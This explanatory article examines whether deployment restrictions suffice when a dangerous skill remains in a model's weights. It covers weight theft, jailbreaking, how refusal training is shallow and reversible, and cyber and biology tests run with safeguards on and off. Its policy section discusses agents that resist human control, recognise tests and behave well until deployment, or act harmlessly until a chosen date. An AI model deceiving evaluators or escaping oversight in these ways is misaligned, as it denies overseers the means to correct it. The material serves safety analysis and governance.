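# Dangerous skill left in model weights when safety depends on deployment restrictions

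## Where a limit can be placed: in training or in deployment

A large AI model, of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of billions of numbers called weights. Training software adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's output, and whatever the model learns is stored in them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or train it further.

Some of what a model learns is dangerous in the wrong hands, such as how to break into a computer network or work with a pathogen. A developer can set a limit in training, by choosing data, tasks and rewards so that the model never acquires a dangerous skill, or by trying to remove the skill afterwards. It can also set a limit in deployment, when customers use the finished model, by screening requests, withholding tools and deciding who gets an account. Deployment restrictions do not change the weights, so the skill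 remains there, and theft, open release or a change of company policy can make it usable. How much this matters depends on what exactly remains in the weights and how hard it is to extract.

### What each stage of training leaves in the weights

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps in developing a model. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that developers find it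 hard to remove or substantially change that knowledge later.

Fine-tuning, which follows pretraining, is further training on a comparatively small amount of data. One form is outcome-based reinforcement learning, which Bengio and colleagues call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a whole task, a checker scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Mathematics and programming suit the method because software can check the answer. The model has no worked example to imitate, so this stage adds fewer facts to the weights than ways of working, such as splitting the problem up, running a test, reading the error message and trying again. Agentic skill is the ability to pursue a goal through many such steps with tools, correcting errors on the way. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly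 from post-training (everything after pretraining) and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from larger models. A developer who wants to keep a skill out of the weights therefore has to watch the tasks it rewards as well as the text it collects.

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests, often with the help of people who rate its answers. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes training models to resist misuse, even when they already have the dangerous knowledge, from stopping a capability from forming.

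Suppose a company builds a coding agent that finds and repairs security faults in its customers' software. During pretraining, the model learns from public code, manuals and accounts of past break-ins. During reinforcement learning, it works through thousands of broken programs, and some tasks reward it for proving that a fault is real by triggering it. Refusal training then teaches it to decline when a user asks for an attack on somebody else's system. The company also deliberately removes material on industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and waterworks, from the training data and sets no tasks about them. After training, the weights contain considerable skill at attacking ordinary software and a tendency to refuse requests to attack other people's systems, but no comparable skill with industrial control systems.

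### What surrounds the weights in a hosted service

The company runs the model on its own computers and sells access instead of giving customers the file. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a *model*, such as GPT-5, from the *system* around it, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. An agent is likewise a model plus tools, joined by code that developers call scaffolding. The company can place a restriction at each point where a model connects to these other parts.

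Access rules are the first limit on a request to the coding agent. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access levels, from models that outsiders cannot use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to weights that anyone may download. A company that hosts its model can also sort customers into tiers, check their identity, and reserve a more permissive version for security firms it has verified. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. This is an intermediate level of access, because the customer changes the model's behaviour but the company keeps the weights and can supervise the changes.

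Next, separate models called classifiers screen requests and answers, and block or reroute the ones that look harmful. If the request passes, tool permissions limit what the agent can do. The imaginary agent may read and edit one customer's code and has no connection to the internet. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, from the research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent can have access without authorisation, or authorisation without access. For example, it may be able to read a social media site but not be authorised to post, or be authorised to post but unable to reach the site. They advise giving an agent the least authority that its task needs.

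Action limits further restrict what the agent can do. The company can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which its actions cannot reach other machines, and can cap the number of commands per session. It can also require an engineer to approve each change before it takes effect. To monitor use, it can log sessions and look for signs of misuse in the agent's written reasoning or internal computations, and it can close the accounts of customers who break the rules.

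These restrictions have drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but filters use computing power and some attacks get past them. Human approval works poorly when decisions come too fast for people to follow, and people tend to trust automated systems more than they should. A sandbox hinders any task that requires acting on the outside world. Developers respond by layering restrictions, so that one may catch what another misses.

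Deployment restrictions are convenient because the company can change them at any time. Casper and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. But a company can also loosen a filter overnight, without any copy of the weights leaving its control.

### Affordances and latent capability

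*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) defines affordances as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system's environment offers it. Examples for a deployed model include being able to browse the web, run code or act without approval. The paper uses the idea to distinguish several senses in which a system "can" do something.

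A system's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do under any hypothetical set of affordances. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it can do with its current affordances. A model that could browse the web but has no internet connection has browsing as an absolute capability but not a contextual one. A trained model that is in storage and not running has no contextual capabilities, though its absolute capabilities are the same as when training ended. A system's *reachable capabilities* include its contextual capabilities and whatever it could do with further affordances it can obtain from its current situation. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers by itself has addition as a reachable capability if it can browse to an online calculator.

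Adding affordances to a system expands what it can do in context, and removing them reduces it, but neither changes the system's absolute capabilities. Training on a fixed set of data does nearly the reverse, because absolute capabilities may grow a great deal while the model can only produce predictions for its trainers. Sharkey and colleagues therefore class guardrails, wider distribution, open release and the leak or theft of weights together, as events that change a system's affordances. For example, stealing the coding agent's weights changes the model's setting without teaching it anything new.

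*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, uses the words differently. It classifies an agent's components and design as affordances, and executing code as a capability.

A latent capability is a skill that a model's weights can produce but that the deployed model does not show. The model may lack an affordance, or training may have given it a tendency, which Sharkey and colleagues call a propensity, not to show the skill. Their example is GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which usually politely refused requests for harmful content but produced it when users "jailbroke" the model by wording their requests to get around the refusal. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On this account, a model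 that refuses has not tried, so its refusals are not evidence that it lacks the skill.

The definition does not sharply separate skills the weights can already produce from skills they could soon learn, because a little further training can add skill as well as uncover it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a fine-tuning method that drastically improved a language model's performance using between 0.1% and 1% of the computing needed for pretraining. It is more useful to ask about recovery cost, meaning the money, data, computing and expertise needed to obtain a skill from weights one already holds. Recovering a skill that comes back after a cleverly worded prompt takes almost none of these. If a skill needs a whole new training programme, the holder might almost as well start from some other model.

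### Which safeguards survive a copy

A common safeguard is either a control on the server, a behaviour the model learned in training, or the absence of a dangerous skill from the weights. The table sorts the coding agent's safeguards into these three groups and shows what remains of each when someone copies only the weights file.

| Safeguard | What it does for the coding agent | Where it lives | In a bare copy of the weights |
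|---|---|---|---|
| Access tiers and identity checks | Only verified security firms get the permissive version | Server | Gone |
| Classifiers | Screen requests and answers for attacks on other people's systems | Server | Gone |
| Tool permissions | One customer's code, no internet | Server | Gone |
| Action limits | Sandbox, capped number of commands | Server | Gone |
| Human approval | An engineer confirms each change | Server | Gone |
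| Monitoring | Logs, closed accounts | Server | Gone |
| Refusal training | Declines to attack strangers' systems | Weights, as learned behaviour | Present, with the skill intact beneath it |
| Data filtering and choice of tasks | No training on industrial control systems | Weights, as missing skill | Present |

Someone who obtains the weights does not need to defeat the server-side safeguards, because they were never in the file. Casper and colleagues note that even when a developer publishes its filters alongside the weights, users can trivially disable them. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) makes the same point about guard models, which remain useful in a hosted service but cannot stop a person with the weights from adapting the model. The copy does not include the scaffolding, the company's prompts or any database the agent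 consulted, and the holder needs computers to run the model. These gaps hinder any use of the skill, but a competent programmer can rebuild much of the scaffolding.

Refusal training is copied along with the weights, but it doesn't protect the copy well. It changes when the model uses a skill without removing the skill, so a person who wants to restore a model's attack skills only has to change when it uses them, not teach it about attacks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews research which found that safety behaviour added by fine-tuning is shallow and easy to reverse for anyone with the weights.

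The gap around industrial control systems is harder to fill, since whoever holds the weights would have to find the missing material, build the tasks and pay for the training. Even so, a developer who intends to leave a gap may struggle to verify that it exists. Sharkey and colleagues warn that behavioural tests can prove that a system has a capability but can never conclusively prove that it lacks one. They also observe that a model may pick up offensive techniques from documentation placed in its prompt, with no change to the weights. The coding agent is already good at attacking ordinary software, and a manual for a water-treatment controller might give it some of the skill it lacks. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that passed a developer's filters. Leaving a gap can also make a model less useful to legitimate customers, especially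 in programming, where Bengio and colleagues note that the same strong coding skill serves both them and attackers.

Unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or skill, is hard to place in the table because a method meant to remove a skill may only suppress it. The practical test is how much training it takes to recover the skill. If it takes about as much as teaching the skill to a model that never had it, the skill was missing. If a small amount of fine-tuning restores it, unlearning belongs in the same row as refusal training.

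## The argument, its premises and its critics

The argument for limiting what a model learns, and not only what it is allowed to do once deployed, depends on five claims. A critic can accept some and reject others.

1. A deployment restriction leaves the dangerous skill in the weights.
2. The restriction is separable from the weights, so somebody can have the weights without it.
3. Theft, open release or a change of company policy will separate the two with some probability while the skill is still dangerous.
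4. The recovery cost is then low.
5. A limit set in training raises that cost.

If all five premises hold, a developer that relies only on deployment restrictions runs a risk it could have reduced by limiting what the model learned. Deployment restrictions still work as long as the developer keeps the weights to itself and leaves the restrictions on. A developer might accept every premise and still train the skill into the model because it judges that legitimate customers would lose too much without it.

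The claim that the skill stays in the weights is empirical, and testers can check it by giving one model the same hazardous tasks with and without its safeguards ("Tests of one model with its safeguards on and off"). If the model does much better without them, its weights still contain the skill.

Server-side controls such as classifiers and access rules are separable by definition, but whether refusal training is separable is an empirical question that the same tests can help answer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that a little fine-tuning can remove such safeguards while leaving the model's capabilities intact. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* cites evidence that even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour, so a user may remove a safeguard without meaning to.

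The probability of separation is a forecast, and past events are only a partial guide to it ("The record of theft and copying", "The record of open release", "The record of changed restrictions"). The three routes also have different consequences. After a theft, the thief has the weights and may pass them on. After an open release, anyone can get them, and Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall them, because copies survive even if a hosting site takes the file down. When a company changes its policy, customers get the skill through the service with almost no effort needed to recover it, but nobody new obtains the weights, and the company can reverse the change later.

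Experiments bear most directly on the two claims about how much effort an attacker needs to get the dangerous skill from a model ("Experiments that remove hazardous knowledge", "Models that were not trained on the risky skill"). Researchers disagree about whether training-side limits increase that effort by much. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the pretraining data made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best safeguards that developers add afterwards. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) attributes that result to the numerical form the researchers used to represent the model.

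The objection rests on a distinction between what a released model reveals and how it changes under further training. If a developer leaves out a set of harmful documents, the weights may contain no information about them. The model may still learn the subject quickly in later training, because it learned related things from permitted text or because its weights happen to respond strongly to training. The fifth premise therefore requires that the missing knowledge also be hard to restore. The objection dates from October 2026 and concerns filtered data. It does not directly address agentic skill, which a model acquires largely by practising tasks.

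### A ban on building some agents

The strongest related proposal goes further than leaving gaps in what a model learns. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science* whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Governments would also strictly control the resources needed to build such agents and require reporting.

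Michael Cohen, the lead author, discussed the proposal later in 2024 on a Center for AI Policy podcast. The article defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect reward over a long period.

Cohen and colleagues start from the fact that the people who give an agent its reward can also withhold it. An agent that plans well enough therefore has an incentive to remove those people from the process if it gets the chance. It has this incentive even if nobody wrote hostility into its goal, and the same is true of long-term planning agents that learned in other ways.

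Cohen's fuller argument, in an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, rests on several assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and must gather information when the expected benefit outweighs the losses. It must be unable to rule out in advance that interfering with the source of its reward would benefit it, and experimenting with that source must not involve extreme losses. It must also be able to take control. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that the conclusion covers one category of agent, and that the paper leaves open whether developers are likely to build one. A sceptic can therefore accept the reasoning and doubt that real models will meet the assumptions. Cohen described the chatbots of 2024 as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose strength came from imitating human text.

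The call for a ban, rather than careful testing, comes from a problem with the tests. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, explains that to find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers may have to give it the opportunity. They could instead offer a fake opportunity in a sandbox and shut the agent down if it tried to escape, but this works only while the agent is fooled. An agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until deployment, so its good behaviour is no evidence of how it would act once deployed. Cohen expects that fake tests could succeed for years on weaker agents, and that hundreds of papers could report the success, without any of it applying to the first agent that recognises the test.

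Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment. This finding supports Cohen's doubts about testing, but it does not establish that a model that recognises a test also has the goal of escaping.

This reasoning does not depend on leaked weights, as two imaginary models show. The first is a highly capable long-term planner on a server that cannot be broken into, owned by a company that will never release it or relax its restrictions. Cohen and colleagues would still forbid it, because its owner cannot establish that it is safe to run. The argument from skill in the weights does not apply, because its third premise is false here. The second model only imitates human writing and has no long-term goals, but it knows a great deal about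 pathogens. Cohen would allow pure imitators, because he thinks that however well they imitate people, they will not direct their abilities towards radically superhuman activities. The argument from skill in the weights applies to this model, since someone who stole it could use what it knows.

The two arguments have to be considered together when deciding whether to exempt imitators. Cohen allows that an imitator might develop more internal ability than its output shows, because predicting what a person will write next can be harder than writing it. He thinks someone could plausibly retrain such a model towards another objective and unlock the hidden ability, though he is unsure how easy this would be. An imitator that is safe while its developer controls it may therefore become a planner if someone else retrains it. If so, a regulator who exempts imitators should also consider who can access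 the weights.

A legal limit would also be difficult to define. Cohen suggests listing the capabilities that would let an agent escape control, then estimating the resources and kind of training needed to produce them. Training computation could serve as a crude proxy. He mentioned figures from ten to the twenty-something up to ten to the thirty-something operations, but did not fix a threshold. He accepts that the rule would stop some harmless systems, and would relax it once researchers can verify that an advanced planner is safe.

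### Limits on how an agent runs

Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, agrees that advanced planning agents could be catastrophic and finds the case against building them compelling, but he disagrees about what regulators should measure. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), Osogami argues that training computation is a poor guide to agents whose reasoning ability comes largely from computation at run time. A model can, for instance, generate many possible next steps, search among them and keep the best, so two agents with identical weights may differ greatly in what they can do.

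He does not propose a cap on run-time computation either. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with run-time computation than with training. Several people can run copies of an agent in parallel without knowing of each other, and more copies make it more likely that one finds a harmful loophole. An agent can also store results and reuse them later, which makes it unclear what counts as one run. Finally, an agent that keeps learning blurs the boundary between running and training.

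Osogami would limit the number of actions an agent may take without human intervention. The developer first defines the action space, the list of things the agent may do, and leaves out actions that are dangerous in themselves. The remaining actions, such as searching the web or calling another program, are harmless one at a time in normal circumstances but can be dangerous in long sequences. If there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take *T* actions in a row. It must then stop or continue under close human supervision. A developer would submit the action space, the limit and the safety evidence to a regulator, which would consider the combined actions of any agents working together.

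The rule's advantage is that anyone running the agent can count its actions, whereas nobody can fully observe the state of the world it acts on. Its weakness is the safety evidence, because, as Osogami notes, an agent may recognise a test or behave harmlessly until a date it has chosen. A good record over *T* − 1 steps is then poor evidence about step *T*, and Cohen distrusts a passed test for the same reason. A cap still restricts a deceptive agent by leaving it fewer steps in which to do harm.

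The proposal offers little for weights outside the developer's control. Osogami suggests that the agent could track its own actions and shut down at the cap, perhaps because the limit is part of its training objective. But a copy of the weights would not include a counter in the surrounding software, and its holder might train away a learned habit of stopping, as can be done with refusals. Osogami concedes that his approach cannot prevent malicious people from exploiting technical loopholes, and relies on legal penalties for developers and deployers who do not comply. The rule is meant for companies that run agents openly and can be taken to court.

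Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose another limit of this kind. They would read signals inside a running model to measure how rigidly an agent holds its preferences, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. "Agency sliders" would then adjust those signals, and regulators could set ceilings for particular industries. Because the method uses internal signals, deceptive answers should distort its measurements less easily. Boddy and Joseph say that it still needs empirical validation. However, the sliders are applied during use, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without them.

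Osogami's point about run-time computation still affects the argument from skill in the weights, because it changes how much stolen weights are worth. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers a scenario in which training computation stays near its 2025 level while the computation behind each answer grows a hundredfold. A thief would avoid the cost of training but still pay the full cost of running the model, so theft would be much less attractive to anyone who wants to run it at scale, such as a rival business. Ord expects open-weight models to matter somewhat less for the same reason.

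He makes an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information that would help them obtain chemical or biological weapons. Because they need only a handful of answers, they can use a lot of computation on each one. The extra computation can also raise a weaker model to the level they need, so they have more models to choose from. Greater reliance on run-time computation therefore protects better against mass use of a stolen model than against a single catastrophic use.

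Abilities that depend on computation at run time can also be trained into the weights. Osogami describes an agent that finds a good sequence of steps by searching and then fine-tunes its model to produce the whole sequence at once. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI trained its o3 model partly on data that an earlier model, o1, had generated through many runs. After such training, anyone who copies the weights also gets a skill that once required a search that took a lot of computation.

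### Whether good security is enough

Another reply accepts that the weights contain the skill and that deployment restrictions stop applying if the weights leave the developer's control, but denies that they will leave. On this view, a developer should train the most useful model it can and spend its effort on protecting the weights. The model keeps the skills that legitimate customers want, and the developer does not have to prove that it really lacks certain knowledge.

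Model weights are a very large file, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) observes that an intruder who has broken into the server must still get that file out over the network, which is harder than stealing an individual customer's data. The paper also assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. But as its title indicates, compressing the weights makes theft easier, so the file's size is a less dependable protection than it first seems.

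*AI Security Priorities* counts protecting weights from the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security, and Bengio and colleagues judge that some of the necessary measures, such as securing the supply of hardware, would probably take years. The section "The record of theft and copying" covers how secure developers are at present. Even if no one could steal the weights, the company itself could still release them or loosen its rules.

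A stronger version of the reply would also restrict the owner. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware could enforce custody of the weights, which would make a company's commitments about deployment and access verifiable, including under agreements between countries. If such hardware worked, and the people who control it could not change its rules, the probability in the third premise might become very small. The remaining case for training-side limits would then rest on misuse through the service itself. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) instead deals with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can obtain. It urges developers to consider not only access controls but also what a model can do once people have it, though it describes unlearning and other protections inside the model as early-stage and technically demanding.

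### A worked example of recovery cost

All the figures in this example are invented to show how the premises fit together. They are not estimates of any real model or attacker.

The company with the coding agent faces a 2 percent chance each year that somebody else obtains the weights or that it switches off its own restrictions. If the chance is the same every year and one year does not affect the next, the chance of avoiding both for three years is 0.98³, or about 0.941, which leaves about a 5.9 percent chance of either happening. For a yearly chance *p* over *n* years, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over ten years the chance is about 18 percent, so a small yearly risk matters more for a skill that stays dangerous for a long time.

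Better security reduces only the part of *p* that comes from theft. Suppose one percentage point of the 2 percent comes from theft and the other from open release or a change of policy. If the company makes theft ten times less likely, the yearly total falls to 1.1 percent and the three-year risk to about 3.3 percent. Even perfect security would leave the three-year risk at about 3 percent.

Next, suppose that three actors, with $1,000, $1 million and $100 million to spend, each get a copy of the weights. Overcoming the coding agent's refusals to attack ordinary software costs $500, and teaching it to attack industrial control systems costs $5 million. All three actors can afford to overcome the refusals, but only the richest can afford the extra training. The company's decision to leave industrial control systems out of training did not change the 5.9 percent figure, but it reduced the number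 of actors who could use the weights to attack those systems.

How much that helps depends on how the weights get out. The $5 million obstacle hardly matters if the thief is a government with $100 million that keeps the copy to itself. If the thief posts the file online, or the company releases it, the obstacle stops the two poorer actors. A training-side limit therefore helps most when copies spread widely, and least against the few attackers able to break into a well-guarded company.

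The actors must also pay to run the model. If each completed job costs $20 in computing, the $1,000 actor can afford 25 jobs after spending $500 on recovery. In Ord's scenario, each job takes a hundred times the computing and costs $2,000, so this actor cannot afford one. The actor with $1 million can still pay for 499, which is plenty for someone who needs the model to succeed once.

The cost of recovering the skill may fall after the weights get out, since people can keep the file while methods improve and computing gets cheaper. If the $5 million cost halved every year, it would be $625,000 after three years, within reach of the actor with $1 million. A developer's test before release measures the cost only at that time, but the cost matters for as long as the skill is dangerous.

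There is one more reason why the $5 million may overstate the protection. An actor who wants to attack industrial control systems does not have to use this company's model. Somebody else may offer a model that already has the skill. A rational actor takes the cheaper route, so the real barrier is the smaller of two amounts, the recovery cost and the price of an equally skilled model from elsewhere:

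barrier = min(recovery cost, price elsewhere)

The price of getting the skill elsewhere should include everything the actor would have to spend, such as the cost of removing another model's refusals. The table compares a skill protected by deployment restrictions, which costs $500 to recover, with a skill the developer kept out of training, which costs $5 million to recover.

| Price of an equally skilled model elsewhere | Barrier when recovery costs $500 | Barrier when recovery costs $5 million | Actors whom the training-side limit shuts out |
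|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $500 | $5 million | Those with $1,000 and $1 million |
| $2,000 | $500 | $2,000 | The one with $1,000 |
| $200 | $200 | $200 | None |

A training-side limit provides its full $5 million of protection when nobody else has a comparable model. Most of that protection disappears when a substitute costs $2,000, and when one costs $200, the developer has given up a useful skill without making anyone safer. The fifth premise, that training-side limits raise the recovery cost, can therefore be true even when the limit doesn't keep the skill from anybody.

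How much one company reduces the risk by leaving out a dangerous skill depends on what other developers do. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If the skill spreads at about that speed, leaving it out of one company's models delays most actors by months, unless other developers leave it out too. Restrictions on a hosted model may not stop the spread either. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* cites work suggesting that even a safeguarded model's answers can help people train harmful capabilities into another model.

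The same calculation can mislead a developer who is deciding whether to release a model. Bengio and colleagues describe marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, and warn that small additions can accumulate. Suppose a substitute costs $2,000 and each new open model cuts that price by 10 percent. Each developer can truthfully say its release changed little. After seven releases the price is about $960, which the actor with $1,000 can afford.

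## Tests of one model with its safeguards on and off

Outsiders seldom have access to a leading closed model without its safeguards, so they can seldom test it with and without them. In June 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, made such a comparison possible by releasing one model as two products.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a safety report released with the models, explains that the two products have the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and Anthropic at first offered it only to vetted partners who defend critical software.

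### How Fable 5 withholds the skill

Anthropic screens Fable 5's traffic for harmful cyber use in two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the numbers the model computes internally, checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a classifier. The classifier takes the probe's result into account when deciding whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden cyber conversations and on attacks that its automated systems had generated. It weighted this material towards long agentic tasks because those make widespread abuse possible.

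When Anthropic's apps block a request, the weaker model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted in to the same fallback. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to distil the model, and work on building frontier AI systems.

The safeguards run on the server, so the two products share whatever refusals the model learned in training. Anthropic sent a standard set of harmful requests to both and judged 96.94 percent of Fable 5's responses harmless, against 97.09 percent for Mythos 5, a difference within the margin of error. Comparing the two products therefore measures only the effect of the server-side controls. Because both products use the same weights, a thief who copied Fable 5's would also have Mythos 5's.

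### What the weights can do without the classifiers

Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. One of them, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark built on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to write an exploit, a program that lets an attacker take advantage of the vulnerability. Software awards up to 16 flags for progress, from triggering the vulnerability to running any code the attacker chooses. Each attempt can last up to 300 turns. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 flags in the half of attempts where the test software told it to keep trying if it stopped early, and 10.44 in the others.

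In OSS-Fuzz, a test Anthropic developed, the model gets about 830 starting points in 228 fully patched open-source projects, with no hint about where a fault might be. It scores 0.2 for causing a crash and 1.0 for taking over the program's control flow. In the Firefox test, the model starts from 50 groups of known crashes and must produce a working exploit. The target is only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that protects real users. In CyberGym, the model gets general descriptions of 1,507 known faults and must reproduce each fault.

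Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) gives results for the successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Like their predecessors, the two models have identical weights. Opus 4.8 still answered Fable 5.1's blocked cyber requests, although Anthropic had by then released the stronger Claude Opus 5. The table compares Opus 4.8 with the two Mythos versions. The ExploitBench figures for Mythos come from the attempts that included prompts to keep going.

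| Test | Measure | Opus 4.8 (fallback) | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Average flags, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.75 | 12.61 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with a crash or better | 61.5% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a full exploit | 8.8% | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| CyberGym | Known faults reproduced in one try | 78.1% | 83.8% | Test retired |

Mythos 5 was only slightly better than the fallback model, Opus 4.8, at reproducing a known fault, but it was ten times as likely to build a working Firefox exploit. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control but got no further. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5 earned the top grade on 13 targets, while Opus 4.8's best grade was 0.6, on one target. Fable 5's users therefore still get considerable help with finding faults, and the fallback mainly keeps them from getting help with the last steps of an attack.

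The newer weights also improved at those last steps. Mythos 5.1 caused crashes on OSS-Fuzz about as often as Mythos 5, but it earned the top grade on 17 targets and produced a full exploit in 222 of 410 ExploitBench attempts. Blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8, so the gap between what the weights could do and what an ordinary customer could get from them grew between June and September.

There is less evidence from the arm with safeguards on, because Anthropic published no cyber scores for Fable 5. It reasons that the classifiers fired consistently on all its cyber tests, so Fable 5 must perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The table therefore uses Opus 4.8 in place of Fable 5. On ExploitBench, Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes. Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but the safeguards took an average of 27 turns to step in, and a user could keep whatever the stronger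 model produced before then. Only a scored run of Fable 5 with the fallback active would show how much those turns improve the results.

The classifiers are hard for a customer to get past. Anthropic reports that a public contest, run on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, had drawn about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, totalling roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks, and contestants unlocked individual tasks only twice. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards.

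The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, got further. Its testers got answers to single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours, and after about two more days they sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get it to complete a long task before the release, though the safeguards they had to work around would not slow down someone with a copy of the weights.

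AISI also tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated networks. The model took over a small company network with weak security in 6 of 10 attempts, but it never completed a similar network with basic defences or a simulated industrial control system. AISI concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside them.

### Biological skill without the safeguards

Anthropic's biology exercises with human participants compared generalists with specialists, or people who had the model with people who had only the internet. Anthropic did not run Fable 5 and Mythos 5 side by side in biology. Participants mostly used a third version, an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without the safeguards against harmful requests. The exercises show what people could do with the model when it did not refuse, but they do not measure how much Fable 5's classifiers block.

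In the exercise with the strongest result, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in language models to design a defence for rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure how long the work takes without it.

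Results were more mixed in a weapons trial, in which five teams of three worked on catastrophic biological scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high help from the model on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model proposed overcomplicated designs and over-optimistic plans, and recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether any of the designs would work.

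Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons of these kinds, and CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judges that it falls short of CB-2, though less clearly than earlier models did. The company still thinks that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

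Anthropic also believes that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting those biology capabilities without the safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. It does not currently judge that such states are prioritizing this. So for biology, Anthropic accepts that the skill is in the weights and that theft could separate it from the safeguards.

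The September results changed little. Anthropic repeated the rice exercise with five biologists, and this time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Biology experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. One chemist gave it 0. Anthropic again treated the first threshold as reached, but not the second.

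### OpenAI's models with the classifiers off

AISI has also tested OpenAI's models with the classifiers off. These tests included no runs with the safeguards on, so they can show what skill the weights contain but not how much of it the safeguards block. OpenAI says that in one test, AISI disabled the classifiers to measure the model's underlying capability.

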